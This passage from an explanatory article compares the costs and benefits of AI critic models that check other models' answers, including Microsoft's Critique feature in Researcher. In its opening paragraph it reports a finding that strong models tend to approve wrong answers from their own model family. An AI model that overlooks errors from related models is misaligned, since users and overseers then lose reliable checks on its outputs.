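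A critic from another developer needn't cost more than one from the same developer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 open models on nine kinds of tasks. They measured a checker's benefit as the accuracy of the answers it accepted minus the answering model's overall accuracy. The benefit was largest when the two models came from different families and smallest when a model checked itself. Strong models were also more likely to approve wrong answers from their own family.

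Part of this advantage may come from how Lu and colleagues averaged the results. The models outside a strong family were mostly weaker, so that family's checkers had more errors to catch there. Gorbett and colleagues found only a small reduction in shared mistakes. Still, if two cheap critics are equally good and cost the same, the one from another developer is the better choice.

For factual questions, retrieved passages are a strong alternative, as the DeepMind experiments and the CSIRO study suggest. Retrieving them costs little, but reading them takes time.

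An automatic test is better still where one exists, because nobody has to read anything until it fails. A cheap critic could propose these tests. In the tree-building problem described earlier, it would only have to suggest running the program with three nodes and a target of 3. If the program passed, the software could discard the objection without showing it to the user. The critic still has to know the right output, or someone has to check it, because a correct program will fail a test that expects the wrong output. Most questions about leases or medicines can't be tested this way.

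### Counting the user's time

The user's time may cost more than the model's fee. In the tutoring study, people took about 6 to 7 seconds per item when they saw only GPT-4's verdict and 10 to 12 seconds with a written explanation. At $12 an hour, the rate CSIRO paid its participants, 5 extra seconds cost about 1.7 cents, almost as much as the 2 cents Moon paid for a call to GPT-5.6 Terra. Highlights took as long to use as explanations, and neither made people more accurate.

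Checking an objection takes much longer. In the example below, two critics review 1,000 answers, of which 5% are wrong. Both catch 60% of the errors, but the better critic raises fewer false objections. They cost 2 and 7 cents a call, the prices Moon paid for Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The other values are invented, including the two minutes to check each objection.

| Per 1,000 answers | Cheap critic | Better critic |
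|---|---|---|
| False objection rate | 10% | 3% |
| Model fees | $20 | $70 |
| Objections to check | 125 | About 59 |
| Checking time | 4.2 hours | 2 hours |
| Total if time is worth $12 an hour | $70 | $93 |
| Total if time is worth $50 an hour | $228 | $168 |

Counting the time the user spends checking objections, the cheap critic costs less only if that time is worth under about $23 an hour. For a professional, a critic that costs more than three times as much per review can be cheaper overall. Users who accept or reject objections without checking them avoid the cost of that time, but the critic's mistakes then affect more of their decisions.

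### Critiques the user never sees

Microsoft's Critique feature saves users reading time by not showing them the review. It is part of Researcher, an agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot that writes reports from web pages and company documents. GPT drafts the report, then Claude checks its sources, looks for gaps and unsupported claims, and revises it before the user gets it. Claude does a full second round of reasoning on a long report, so it is not a cheap critic here.

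Microsoft announced the feature in March 2026 in the post *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026). It tested the feature on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks in ten fields. With Critique, Researcher scored 7.0 points higher than the best system in DRACO's original paper, Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is between two companies' products, so it doesn't show how much the review contributed.

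The post also compares Researcher with and without the second model. Critique added 3.33 points for breadth and depth of analysis, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy. These gains were statistically significant, but GPT-5.2 graded the reports, and a model may score a fuller, better organized report higher for reasons that matter less to the reader. The post doesn't compare Critique with Claude writing the report alone, or with a second GPT revision at the same cost. By the standard Zhang and Shrestha propose, the comparison with Claude alone is the most important one to add.

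A hidden critic has to be more precise than a visible one, because nobody can overrule its false objections. If the critic from the earlier example rewrote every answer it objected to, it could fix at most 30 wrong answers per 1,000 and might spoil 95 right ones. People who read the same objections would reject only 9.5 right answers if they believed one false objection in ten. Hiding a critic is reasonable only if it is strong enough to improve most of the answers it changes.

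Users also may not know that a second model has changed the report. One Microsoft help page describes Critique as the default when an organization allows Claude, while another gives instructions for selecting it from a menu. In August, Microsoft's roadmap (2026) still listed the feature as in development, with a general release planned for December.

Researcher also has a mode called Model Council, in which GPT and Claude each write a full report without access to the other's, so neither can simply follow it. A third model then summarizes where the reports agree and differ. The user can see the disagreements and look up the disputed facts, but has to read parts of two long reports to settle them.
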